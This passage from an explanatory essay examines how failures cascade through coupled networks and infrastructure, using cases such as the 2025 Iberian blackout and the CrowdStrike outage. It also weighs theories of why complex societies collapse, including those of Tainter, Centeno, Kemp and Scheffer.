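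This is a plausible account of incentives, but there is little direct evidence that real systems end up near a threshold. A firm that keeps running out of components has good reason to hold more stock. Systems would therefore drift towards the threshold only if operators could not see the danger or if other people bore much of the harm. Moran, Pijpers and colleagues themselves call for more realistic supply chain models and a search for signs of the threshold in production data. Bouchaud, who co-wrote both papers on delays, warns that analogies between economies and physical systems may be misleading.

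One of their railway examples is from 3 February 2012, when winter weather caused scattered delays on the Dutch railways in the early morning. The delays worsened through the day until staff lost track of the situation and a significant part of the network shut down. That looks like accumulating delay, but one day of bad weather is not enough to show that larger buffers would have prevented the shutdown.

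In a later version of the argument, whose abstract MindBlog reposted in 2025, the researchers write that at the critical point "the smallest of perturbations can lead to a systemic collapse". Collapse here means only that a schedule stops working.

### Two networks that need each other

A failure can also spread between two networks that depend on each other, as power and communications networks do. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues built a simple model of such a pair in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). Networks A and B have the same number of nodes, with random links inside each network. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other.

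A node works only if its partner works and if it belongs to the giant component, the one connected group that contains a sizeable share of its network. A power station cut off from the main grid therefore counts as failed, even if it could still supply its own town. The cascade then runs in rounds:

1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. Without those nodes, A breaks into pieces. Nodes outside the giant component stop working, and so do their partners in B.
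3. B has now lost nodes twice and breaks up in turn. Nodes outside its giant component stop working and disable their partners in A.
4. The damage passes back and forth until the same set of nodes is connected in both networks, or until nothing works.

For a single random network with an average of k links per node, the giant component disappears when fewer than 1/k of the nodes survive the initial failure. For two coupled networks, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated a threshold of 2.4554/k. (Their abstract gives the constant as 2.445, apparently by mistake, since their derivation gives 2.4554.) With an average of four links per node, the threshold is 25% for a single network and 61.4% for the coupled pair.

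The coupled pair also fails differently. The figures below come from solving Buldyrev and colleagues' equations for very large networks with four links per node.

| Nodes lost in the initial failure | Still working at the end: single network | Still working at the end: coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

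The single network shrinks gradually to nothing. At the threshold, about 31% of the coupled pair's nodes still work, but slightly more initial damage destroys the pair. An engineer who tested the pair with losses of 20% and then 35% would see the damage grow steadily and might expect a 40% loss to be only somewhat worse.

However, the collapse takes 15 rounds. After an initial loss of 40%, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, 43% and 39% in the first three rounds. It takes eight more rounds to reach 25%, then only four to reach zero. *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (Zhou, Bashan and colleagues, 2018) explains the slow middle phase using R, the average number of further failures each failure causes. At first both networks are well connected, so R is below 1 and the cascade weakens. As the networks thin out, R rises to about 1 and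 the cascade continues at a nearly constant rate. Chance then largely decides whether it dies out or wears the networks down until R exceeds 1. Close to the threshold, the length of this phase grows with the cube root of the number of nodes, so it lasts about ten times as long in a network a thousand times larger. In principle, the slow phase would give people time to intervene, though a round in the model has no fixed length in minutes or hours.

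Hubs, which are nodes with an unusually large number of links, help a single network survive random failures, because most failures hit nodes with few links and the hubs hold the rest together. When two networks are coupled, however, a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. Among networks with the same average number of links, those with a few large hubs and many poorly connected nodes are therefore more fragile than the others when coupled at random, even though they are more robust alone.

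### When coupled networks fail gradually

Whether the networks collapse abruptly depends on how strongly they are coupled. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews versions of the model in which some nodes can work without a partner, as a communications server can if it has emergency power. When 80% of the nodes depended on the other network, the pair still collapsed suddenly. When only 10% did, the share of working nodes declined smoothly, much as it does in a single network. Backup power protects the servers that have it and also weakens the feedback that destroys the rest.

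The distance between dependent nodes also affects how failures spread. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes two flat grids in which each node depends on a node within a certain range in the other grid. If the range is very short, damage stays local and the grids fail gradually. At longer ranges, they fail abruptly. In some of these cases, a hole above a critical size can spread from anywhere in the grid until nothing works. The critical size does not increase with the size of the grid, so a large system of this kind would be no safer from a local disaster than a small one.

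According to Gross and colleagues, the theory could not be proved on real infrastructure because researchers cannot control such systems. They and others tested the mechanism in a laboratory, using two networks of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when they are cold enough. On its own, each network lost its superconductivity gradually as the temperature rose. The researchers then stacked the networks, separated by a layer that blocked electricity but conducted heat. When a spot in one network lost its superconductivity, it warmed the other network, causing more spots there to fail and send heat back. The coupled networks changed state abruptly and at the same temperature. The experiment shows that mutual dependence can make a gradual change sudden in a physical system. It gives no evidence that power stations and communications servers depend on each other in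 the same way.

### A test on the Polish power grid

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, asked whether the simple model's conclusions hold when electricity is modelled more realistically. They modelled Poland's high-voltage grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines and transformers. The grid averages about 2.42 links per node, slightly below the 2.4554 that a pair of coupled random networks needs to avoid falling apart even without initial damage. Power grids are not random networks, so the formula behind this threshold cannot be applied to them directly.

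Failures also spread differently in a grid than in Buldyrev's model, where a node fails when it loses its connection or its partner. When a power line fails, its current immediately shifts to all the parallel routes, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali and colleagues calculated these flows after every failure, disconnected the most overloaded line, and repeated the process until no line was overloaded or 30 simulated minutes had passed.

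The researchers then added a communications network. They copied the grid's layout, because control networks usually follow the equipment they control, and moved 10% of the links at random. Every simulated minute, a control centre collected measurements from the nodes it could reach, calculated the smallest cuts in generation and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines, and sent out the commands. Cutting demand means disconnecting some customers on purpose, which can prevent a much larger blackout.

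The researchers compared three designs:

| Design | If a node loses power | If a node loses communications | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Its communications always fail | Its generators and customers shut down immediately | Less robust |
| Intermediate | Its communications may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand cut off | It keeps running without central control | More robust |
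| Ideal | Its communications keep working | It keeps running without central control | More robust, with the largest gain |

To compare levels of coupling, the researchers made 5% of the nodes, or about 119, fail at random at the start of each simulation. They measured robustness as the chance that the grid could still serve at least half of its original demand at the end, estimated from 1,000 random sets of initial failures. As they connected more grid nodes to the communications network, this chance rose steadily in the Intermediate and Ideal designs, peaking when every node was connected, but fell in the Vulnerable design. An earlier version of the work, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), also measured the average share of demand served. By that measure, coupling did only slight harm even in the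 Vulnerable design.

When Korkali and colleagues applied Buldyrev's rules to the same Polish grid, every increase in coupling made it less robust. They found the same disagreement between the models when they replaced the grid's layout with four artificial ones, so the layout does not explain it.

The results conflict mainly because the connections do different things. In Buldyrev's model, only failures pass between the networks. The power stations gain nothing from the communications network, so removing connections can only help. In the Polish simulations, the connections also carry measurements and commands that can stop a cascade. A power station that loses communications stops working in Buldyrev's model, but continues under local control in the Intermediate and Ideal designs.

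Actual practice is closer to the Intermediate and Ideal designs. Korkali and colleagues report that communications equipment at grid nodes almost always has batteries, and that grids control their frequency mostly through local equipment that needs no communications. They also dispute one of the main examples behind the simpler model, the 2003 Italian blackout. Havlin and colleagues attribute its spread to the coupling between the power and communications networks, but Korkali and colleagues cite reports that communications failures prolonged the blackout by slowing repairs to the grid, and did not widen it.

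Even so, the Polish results do not show that coupling is safe. The simplified method of calculating power flows becomes particularly inaccurate for very large cascades, which matter most for catastrophic risk. The simulations also omit several ways real grids fail, including voltage collapse. The simulated control centre always calculates the best response from correct measurements, whereas a real one could receive false data or send a harmful command through the same connections. The 30-minute limit leaves out what happens when batteries run down in a long blackout. Finally, the initial failures were random, but a common-cause failure, such as a fault in software or in an AI model that many operators use, could disable much of the control network just when the grid needed it.

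In both models, however, coupling is most dangerous when each network's failure quickly disables the other, and backup power weakens this loop. The number of connections is therefore different from the tightness of coupling in Perrow's sense. A new communications link with its own battery adds a connection to the grid but also gives operators more time and more ways to respond, whereas the same link without a battery creates another way to fail if a power station cannot run without it. Korkali and colleagues suggest batteries for traffic signals on important roads as a cheap way to loosen the coupling between electricity and transport.

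### Rarer but larger failures

Coupling can make small failures less common and very large ones more likely. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) illustrates this with 100 ladders that each have a one-in-ten chance of falling. If they stand separately, ten will fall on average, and the chance that all of them fall is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, because the others steady it, but they may now all fall at once.

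Suppose that the tied ladders fall only as a group, with a chance of 1%. The ropes have cut each ladder's risk from 10% to 1% and the average number of falls from ten to one, but they have also raised the chance of losing all 100 ladders from effectively zero to 1%. Because a 1% chance of losing everything replaces an average loss of ten ladders, the ropes do more harm than good if losing all 100 at once is more than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. That is probably not true of ladders, but it could well be true of food supplies, because a region that loses its harvest can import food only if other regions still have some.

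Simulations of more complicated systems have produced the same pattern. In the model in *Cascades of Failure and Extinction in Evolving Complex Systems*, more connections made the members of a system fitter on average but raised the chance of a nearly global failure, although that chance remained very low. Korkali and colleagues cite a study in which connecting two similar flow networks reduced each network's own risk of failure but increased the risk that both would fail together. The Polish simulations do not contradict this, because they measured how well the grid withstood initial failures of chosen sizes, not how often failures of each size would occur.

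The exchange is hard to detect from experience. If the tied ladders face their 1% risk once a year, there is a 37% chance that they will stand for a century (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and during that time observers would see only that falls had stopped.

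## Why most large failures stop short of collapse

A failure has to last as well as spread before it can cause a societal collapse, and most large failures end within hours or days. In the network models, a cascade can run until nothing works. Such a cascade completely shut down the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal in less than half a minute on 28 April 2025, but almost everyone had electricity again by the next morning.

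### The Iberian blackout

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by engineers from Austria and Hungary to investigate the blackout of 28 April 2025. Excess voltage caused the blackout, which ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

Excessive voltage can damage equipment, so power plants disconnect when the voltage passes a set level. Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which moves back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage.

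Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, power began to oscillate between distant parts of the European grid. The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure, switching on extra lines and reducing the flow from Spain to France. The oscillations died down. The lines now carried less power and the voltage rose, but it stayed within the permitted range. The blackout then unfolded in 27 seconds, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) and *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

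| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts (MW) of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
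| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |

The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage, which disconnected more plants. By 12:33:18, Spain had lost about 2,500 MW of generation, including smaller units, which was roughly a tenth of its demand, and the cascade could already no longer be stopped.

Several things could have stopped the failure earlier. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, while Portugal allowed 420, so Spanish plants had little margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which they would disconnect. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 they had connected only about 58% of the available capacity, and they had no time to connect the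 rest.

The automatic defences acted but could not correct the fault. They disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, a sign of too little generation. In the Polish simulations, the control centre stopped cascades by cutting demand. In Spain the problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers takes load off the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. This case fits Perrow's warning that a prepared response may be wrong for an unforeseen combination of faults. Part of the combination is still unexplained, as the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the third group disconnected (T&D World, *The Iberian Outage*, 2026).

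Nothing stopped the cascade inside Spain and Portugal, but protective devices cut the lines at the French border before the disturbance could travel deeper into Europe. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) gives the demand lost as 25,638 MW in Spain, 5,900 MW in Portugal and 7 MW in France. The separation protected the French grid but also cut Iberia off from outside support just as its own generation was failing.

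### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps and controls run on it. A grid that has shut down completely must therefore get power from a neighbour or from plants capable of a black start, meaning a start without outside supply. In Spain, the grid operator Red Eléctrica had the Hernani substation working through the French connection by 12:43, ten minutes after the blackout, and Morocco also supplied power. Spanish plants then made black starts. Some first attempts failed, but by 15:30 Spain had eight separate islands of working grid (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

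Portugal instead began with black starts at two power plants and used the connection to Spain later. Its transmission system was back at 00:22. In Spain, Red Eléctrica had all its substations working by 04:00 and had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00. Portugal's restart is more encouraging than Spain's for anyone worried about a continent-wide blackout, because it began without a working neighbour.

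In the meantime, people got by on batteries, generators and improvisation. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025) report in *Blackout in Spain* that none of the country's emergency medical services had a plan for a blackout. Mobile phone masts stopped working as their batteries ran down, and most petrol stations could not pump fuel. Some ambulance crews had older radios that still worked but did not know how to use them. The services suspended non-urgent transport, and ambulances stationed at hospitals drew power from the hospitals' generators. Patients at home were in more danger. A portable oxygen concentrator runs for two to eight hours on its battery, and at least one person died when a home ventilator lost power.

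The official death toll from the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout was eight, including seven in Spain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 more deaths from all causes than expected without the blackout, over the day it happened and the next two days (95% interval 28 to 300). Most were women over 84. Portugal had no clear increase, and in Spain the excess was no longer detectable over the full week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The weather was mild during the blackout. A blackout in Tokyo after a typhoon in 2019 raised deaths by about 11% over three days, compared with 2.4% in Spain.

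### A faulty update

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a common-cause failure, in which many parts fail together because they share a flaw. CrowdStrike sells security software that large organisations run on their Windows computers, and it sends those computers new detection rules several times a day. On 19 July it sent a faulty file to all of them at once, and the failure hardly spread from one computer to another.

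CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a small flaw: one part of the software expected 21 pieces of information and another supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February without doing harm, because every earlier rule, including those used in testing, accepted any value in the 21st position. The July file contained the first rule that checked that position, so computers tried to read a value that did not exist and crashed.

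CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024). The fault did not affect computers that were switched off during that time, or those running other operating systems or security products. Withdrawing the file did not fix the millions of machines that had already crashed, which technicians had to repair by hand, one at a time. By 29 July about 99% were back online. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, which send a new file to a small group of computers first and would probably have kept this fault small.

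*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals by scanning their internet services from outside. The scans detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. About 58% of the outages the study timed ended within six hours, and 7.8% lasted more than 48 hours. The affected services included fetal monitoring and access to patients' medical images. The scans could not show whether staff found a way to carry on, so the count measures lost technology, not harm to patients.

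Recovery from the CrowdStrike outage was quick partly because nobody was trying to prevent it. CrowdStrike knew what it had sent, published a fix and left customers' data intact. An attacker with the same access could have erased that data. When a successful cyberattack forces a hospital to work without its normal systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

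### A blocked canal

The container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal on 23 March 2021 and blocked it for six days. About 12% of world trade normally passed through the canal. More than 400 ships were left waiting, and others took the longer route around Africa. Dredgers dug sand from under the bow, and tugs pulled the ship free at high tide on 29 March. The queue was gone by 3 April, although ports in Europe had to handle ships arriving in bunches.

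This was the kind of delay that Moran and colleagues model, and the buffers were mostly large enough. Ships could also avoid the canal for much longer when they had to. After armed attacks on shipping in the Red Sea began in late 2023, traffic through Suez fell by about half in early 2024, and much of the diverted traffic went round Africa at higher cost. The longer route required spare ships and fuel, and both were available.

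### Seven outages in a week

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a run of failures in the United States looked to many people like a single spreading event. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list them with the causes that the organisations gave:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other 365 services, worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
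| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Its communications network, grounding flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in the network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Its own systems, delaying departures | None reported |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins to its website and app | A technical issue |
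| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to software patching. He said AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and an alert in October had set off a rush to patch them. Some of the NSA's systems did not restart properly afterward, which is compatible with the agency's own reference to maintenance.

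Independent events bunch together more often than people expect. Suppose outages large enough for the national news happen at random, once a week on average. The chance of four or more in a particular week is only about 2%, but the chance that at least one week in a year will have four or more is about 63%. The chance of a week with seven is only about 0.4% over a year, but it rises to 21% if the average is two a week. These chances depend heavily on what counts as a large outage, and that standard probably changed during the week in question. A sign-in fault at a hotel chain would hardly have been national news if airports and banks had been working normally.

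To show that the outages were coupled, investigators would need to find a path from one failure to the next, or a fault that several organisations shared. In the CrowdStrike case, that evidence was the faulty file. No such evidence has appeared for the November outages, and the stated causes differ. Microsoft began installing its defective fix before the PHP alert, so the rush to patch PHP cannot explain both Microsoft's outage and the NSA's. However, the organisations were largely investigating themselves, and two weeks is a short time to rule out a connection.

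Besides coupling and pure chance, pressure to patch quickly could make outages more frequent everywhere without any one of them causing another. In that case, slower releases and better testing might help a lot, while separating the organisations' networks would do little good.

### What stopped these failures

| What helped | Where it worked | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Protective devices cut Iberia's lines to France | A shared fault that is already on both sides |
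| Restart capacity | Two Portuguese plants started without outside power | Damaged plants, or control equipment with flat batteries |
| Manual work | Technicians repaired crashed computers by hand | Too few skilled people, or no fuel to reach the sites |
| Substitution | Ships went round Africa, and hospitals used generators | An alternative that needs the same scarce input |
| Outside help | France and Morocco supplied power to Spain | A failure that also disables the helpers |

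During the Iberian blackout, automatic protection disconnected plants to save them from high voltage. The disconnections drove the cascade, but they also left the plants undamaged, so operators could restart them the same day. A grid whose plants stayed connected longer might have fewer blackouts, but those blackouts could cause more damage.

The entries in the table partly depend on one another. Technicians need phones and fuel, generators need fuel deliveries, and a black start needs communications between plants and control centres. Stored energy keeps all of these going in a short failure, but they would start to fail together as it ran out.

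### If the power stayed off

European rules require grid operators to keep their communications and the substations essential for a restart working for at least 24 hours without outside power. Red Eléctrica restored all its substations in about 15 and a half hours. If the first attempts to restore power had gone much worse, crews might have had to restart parts of the grid with failing phones and no remote control of the switches, which would have prolonged the blackout.

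*Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018), by the US President's National Infrastructure Advisory Council, considers an outage that lasts weeks or months, affects tens of millions of people across several states, and requires more help than electricity companies can give one another. Such an outage would badly impair water, communications, health care and finance. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2011) consider an outage of at least two weeks across several German states in *What happens during a blackout*, a report for the German parliament. They conclude that after a few days the authorities could no longer supply everyone with essential goods, and that social collapse would be hard to prevent.

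Those are expert judgements about a scenario, and the nearest real case was less extreme. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and crews took about 11 months to reconnect the last customers. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the storm and its aftermath caused 2,975 excess deaths in about the first five months. That is about one in 1,100 inhabitants, a far heavier toll than Iberia's, but the island's government and society did not collapse. Ships and aircraft kept arriving from the mainland, which still had power. Most of the world could also still help in the German scenario, so Puerto Rico is some evidence that the German report was too pessimistic about how quickly order breaks down.

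The length of an outage would depend most on damage to equipment. High-voltage transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. A 2012 US Department of Energy study put the usual wait at five to 16 months, and waits have since grown longer. Such waits are manageable when a few transformers fail and factories in other countries are running. If hundreds failed across many countries, buyers would compete for the same factories, some of which might have no electricity themselves.

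### Robustness or luck

One reading of this record is that modern societies are robust. The Iberian blackout cut demand in both grids to zero, the largest loss possible there, and operators still restored the system overnight. Emergency services coped without a plan. People recovered from each failure, even though the causes were very different. On this view, the models exaggerate the danger because they leave out most of what people do once something breaks.

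The other reading is that the sample contains no extreme event. The Iberian blackout covered an extremely large area but was short, while Puerto Rico's lasted extremely long but covered a small area. The helpers were unharmed in every case, and only Puerto Rico's failure involved widespread damage to equipment. The absence of any collapse is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Large interconnected grids have existed for roughly 70 years. If the chance of a grid failure causing a collapse were 4% every year, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 70 years (0.96⁷⁰ ≈ 0.06). The record alone can therefore rule out only fairly high annual risks, and it is compatible with a risk of 1% or 0.1% a year.

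Defenders of the robust reading can reply that smaller failures are evidence too, since thousands of them have tested the same defences and nearly all ended quickly. This record makes collapse from a familiar kind of failure, such as an ordinary software fault or a one-day blackout, look very unlikely. It is weaker evidence about a failure that lasts for months across many countries, because help, fuel and spare parts could then run out together. The coupled networks in Buldyrev's model also survive moderate damage, but a slightly larger loss destroys them.

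People learn from each failure, which should make repeats less likely. CrowdStrike now stages its releases, and ENTSO-E's panel has recommended better voltage control and regular black-start tests. But the automatic defences in Spain and Portugal also came from experience, and they protected against falling frequency rather than rising voltage.

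## Whether growing complexity makes societies fragile

Past failures are a good guide to the future only if societies are not becoming more fragile. If they are, a shock they once absorbed could eventually cause them to collapse. Archaeologists and historians have asked whether this happened to earlier states, and David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, has asked whether it could happen to technological civilisation.

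The historian Alexander Demandt counted 210 proposed explanations for the fall of the Roman Empire. Most of the usual causes of collapse, such as droughts, invasions, epidemics and class conflict, had struck the same societies before without destroying them. Roman argues that blaming the last such event is cherry-picking unless one also explains why the society could no longer cope, which theories of growing fragility try to do.

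### Tainter's argument from diminishing returns

Tainter argues that societies become complex because complexity solves problems. A kingdom with failing harvests may dig canals, appoint officials to run them and train scribes to keep the accounts. All of this takes energy, labour, money and time, as Tainter (2006) notes in *Social complexity and sustainability*. Before people had fossil fuels, they supported complexity mostly by working harder.

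People usually try the easiest and most effective solutions first, so later problems need solutions that take more resources and achieve less. Suppose each canal a kingdom builds uses 10 units of grain a year. The first adds 30 units to the harvest, the second adds 15, and the third adds 8. The marginal return, meaning the gain from each extra unit of investment, falls from 3 to 0.8. The three canals together still add 53 units for the 30 they use, but the third leaves the kingdom 2 units poorer each year.

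In *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter argues that a society can't simply stop investing in solutions, because new problems keep arriving. Once it has used up the cheap solutions, it must pay for expensive ones just to stay where it is. He thinks this makes collapse more likely in two ways. First, the society spends its reserves on everyday costs, so it has to meet the next large shock out of current income. Even if it succeeds, it is weaker when the following shock comes. Second, taxes rise while roads and frontiers deteriorate, so provinces and taxpayers get less from belonging to the state. Some break away, and others stop caring whether it survives.

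Rome is Tainter's best-known example. Its early conquests were so profitable that it could stop taxing its own citizens. Later wars brought in less than they cost, and emperors covered the gap by putting less silver in the coins. Rome had survived severe defeats by Hannibal in the third century BC, but the overtaxed peasants of the late empire offered invaders little resistance. Tainter concludes that if Germanic tribes had not toppled Rome, Arabs, Mongols or Turks would have done so later. But the eastern half of the empire inherited many of the same institutions and lasted about a thousand years longer, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion.

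### How good the evidence for diminishing returns is

Tainter's evidence comes mostly from individual activities. In northern Greece, labour was about 15 times as productive at 200 hours per hectare a year as at 2,000 hours. These figures must refer to the last hours worked, because if they were averages, a farmer who worked ten times as long would have harvested a third less. American dairy farmers raised the annual yield per cow by 50% between 1850 and 1910, but their output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%. Research has also become less productive. Roman reports that the United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers in 1958 as in 1946 to produce the same number of patent applications, and that the efficiency of drug research fell by a factor of 100 between 1950 and 2010.

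One of his measures is much weaker. He divides American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health care, and finds that the result fell between 1930 and 1982. That fall was almost inevitable, because if the share spent on health care doubles, life expectancy must also double to keep the ratio constant.

The better examples show that returns often diminish while the technology stays much the same. A new technology can start a new curve, as milking machines later did for dairy workers. Tainter replies that escaping diminishing returns this way usually depends on more energy, and he notes that some industrial farming consumes more energy than it produces. The benefits of complexity are also hard to measure. If a flood wall only keeps the harvest at its old level, its return looks like zero, but without the wall there might have been no harvest. To show that complexity no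 longer benefits a society, a historian would have to know how the society would have fared without it.

Tainter thinks a society can avoid collapse by simplifying itself or by finding enough new energy to sustain further complexity. These alternatives make his theory more realistic but harder to test, because it is compatible with collapse, simplification and continued growth.

### Centeno's account of connections

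Miguel Centeno and his colleagues at Princeton put less weight on the resources that complexity requires and more on how a society's parts connect. They argue that a society's internal structure usually explains more about whether it collapses than the shock that hits it, because similar shocks can bring down one society and not another. The mechanisms they describe include feedback, thresholds, cascades and several failures coinciding by chance. In 1914, for example, alliances that governments had made for their own safety spread a crisis that began with one assassination.

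They think that leaders make such mechanisms more dangerous by managing badly, for example by overusing resources, tolerating extreme inequality or cutting reserves to gain efficiency. A society could therefore be brittle even if complexity still brought large benefits, which Tainter's theory does not predict. For example, a supply chain with no spare stock can be profitable but brittle.

This account describes collapses better than it predicts them. Some combination of feedback, thresholds and cascades will fit almost any disaster in hindsight, and the same mechanisms operate in societies that survive. Centeno and his colleagues treat the 2008 financial crisis as a severe shock, not a collapse. A proper test would measure buffers and connections before a shock, as Wolf did with refineries, but historians rarely have the records to do that for ancient states.

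### Kemp's account of domination

Luke Kemp offers a rival explanation in his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*. A Publishers Weekly review sums up his thesis as the breakdown of societies through "out-of-control oligarchy". Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a set of hierarchies through which a few people control others' labour and energy. He thinks such hierarchies arise where food is easy to see, steal and store, where a few people control the best weapons, and where the rest cannot easily leave. For instance, a village that lives on smoked fish is easier to dominate than a band of foragers who can walk away.

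In Kemp's account, collapse begins when rulers build institutions that extract wealth from everyone else, and inequality grows. Inequality feeds corruption and makes members of the elite compete for a limited number of high positions. Finally, a drought, war or epidemic brings down a state that might once have survived it. Kemp accepts that a falling return on energy can contribute, but he thinks it rarely causes a collapse alone.

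Kemp and Tainter expect many of the same symptoms, including heavy taxes, empty treasuries and peasants who will not fight. But Tainter thinks the taxes went largely to solving problems, with less and less success, whereas Kemp thinks much of the money enriched and protected the rulers. A complex society with little inequality would help to test the two theories against each other, because Kemp would expect it to last and Tainter would still expect its costs to become unsustainable.

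Some evidence favours Kemp. The archaeologist Peter Peregrine found that societies with wider political participation coped better with disasters. In imperial China, emperors tended to reign longer when their states extracted less. However, the causation could be reversed, since an emperor with no serious enemies can keep taxes low. Kemp also acknowledges that a state that takes little from its people may be too weak to resist a neighbour that takes more.

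Roman's general objection to theories of class conflict also applies here. Inequality and bad rulers are present throughout most states' histories, so they cannot explain why a state collapsed when it did unless they were getting worse. Kemp argues that they do get worse, because the wealthy buy power and use it to protect their wealth. Checking this would require measuring inequality over the lives of many states. According to Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Kemp is aware that 99.99% of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from the historical record.

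### Whether states age

If fragility builds up for any of these reasons, old states should be more likely to end than young ones. Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues, including Kemp, tested this by comparing the lifespans of 324 premodern states (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023). They applied survival analysis, which researchers normally use to study the risk of death in ageing people.

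A state's risk of ending could fall, stay constant or rise as it ages. It would fall under Lindy's law, a rule of thumb Roman describes, which holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. If states were ageless, the risk would be the same every year, and an earlier study of about 40 empires by Samuel Arbesman found a roughly constant risk. If states grow more fragile with age, the risk should rise.

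Scheffer and his colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose over about its first 200 years and then stayed roughly level. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) adds that the pattern also appeared in a second database, Seshat, which had records of 291 polities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state's annual risk of ending climbs steadily from 0.2% at its foundation to 0.8% at age 200 and then stays there. A new state would have an 87% chance of lasting another 50 years, while a 200-year-old state would have a 67% chance. If the annual risk were always 0.5%, the chance would be 78% at any age.

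Many states in these data ended without collapsing. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk warns users of Kemp's data set, MOROS, that it does not distinguish a disaster that killed many people from a change of ruling elite or a loss of independence. The dates are also uncertain. For example, the end of the Byzantine state could be dated to 1204, when crusaders took Constantinople, or to 1453, when the Ottoman Turks did. Scheffer's team used a range of estimates to account for this uncertainty.

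Missing records could also make young states look safer than they were. A kingdom that lasted ten years may have left no trace, or historians may not count it as a state. Adding such cases would raise the estimated risk in the early years and weaken the apparent effect of age. It is also unclear why the risk stops rising after 200 years. States may stop becoming more fragile with age, or the most fragile ones may have already collapsed, leaving sturdier survivors whose individual risks are still rising.

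Even if states do age, the study cannot show why. It lists environmental damage, complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes, so the result is compatible with both Tainter's and Kemp's explanations. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* offers another explanation, based on a simulation in which farming states break down when their populations outgrow the number of elite positions. The first states last around 500 years, while their successors start with larger populations and last only about 200. The simulation reproduces the usual lifespan without any diminishing returns to complexity, but it assumes the breakdown mechanism, so the match does not prove that real states ended this way.

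Only 30% of the simulated states broke down internally, while growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals able to conquer them, and all broke down internally. If real states behaved similarly, most of the states in Scheffer's data would have ended through conquest, which cannot happen to a world system with no neighbours.

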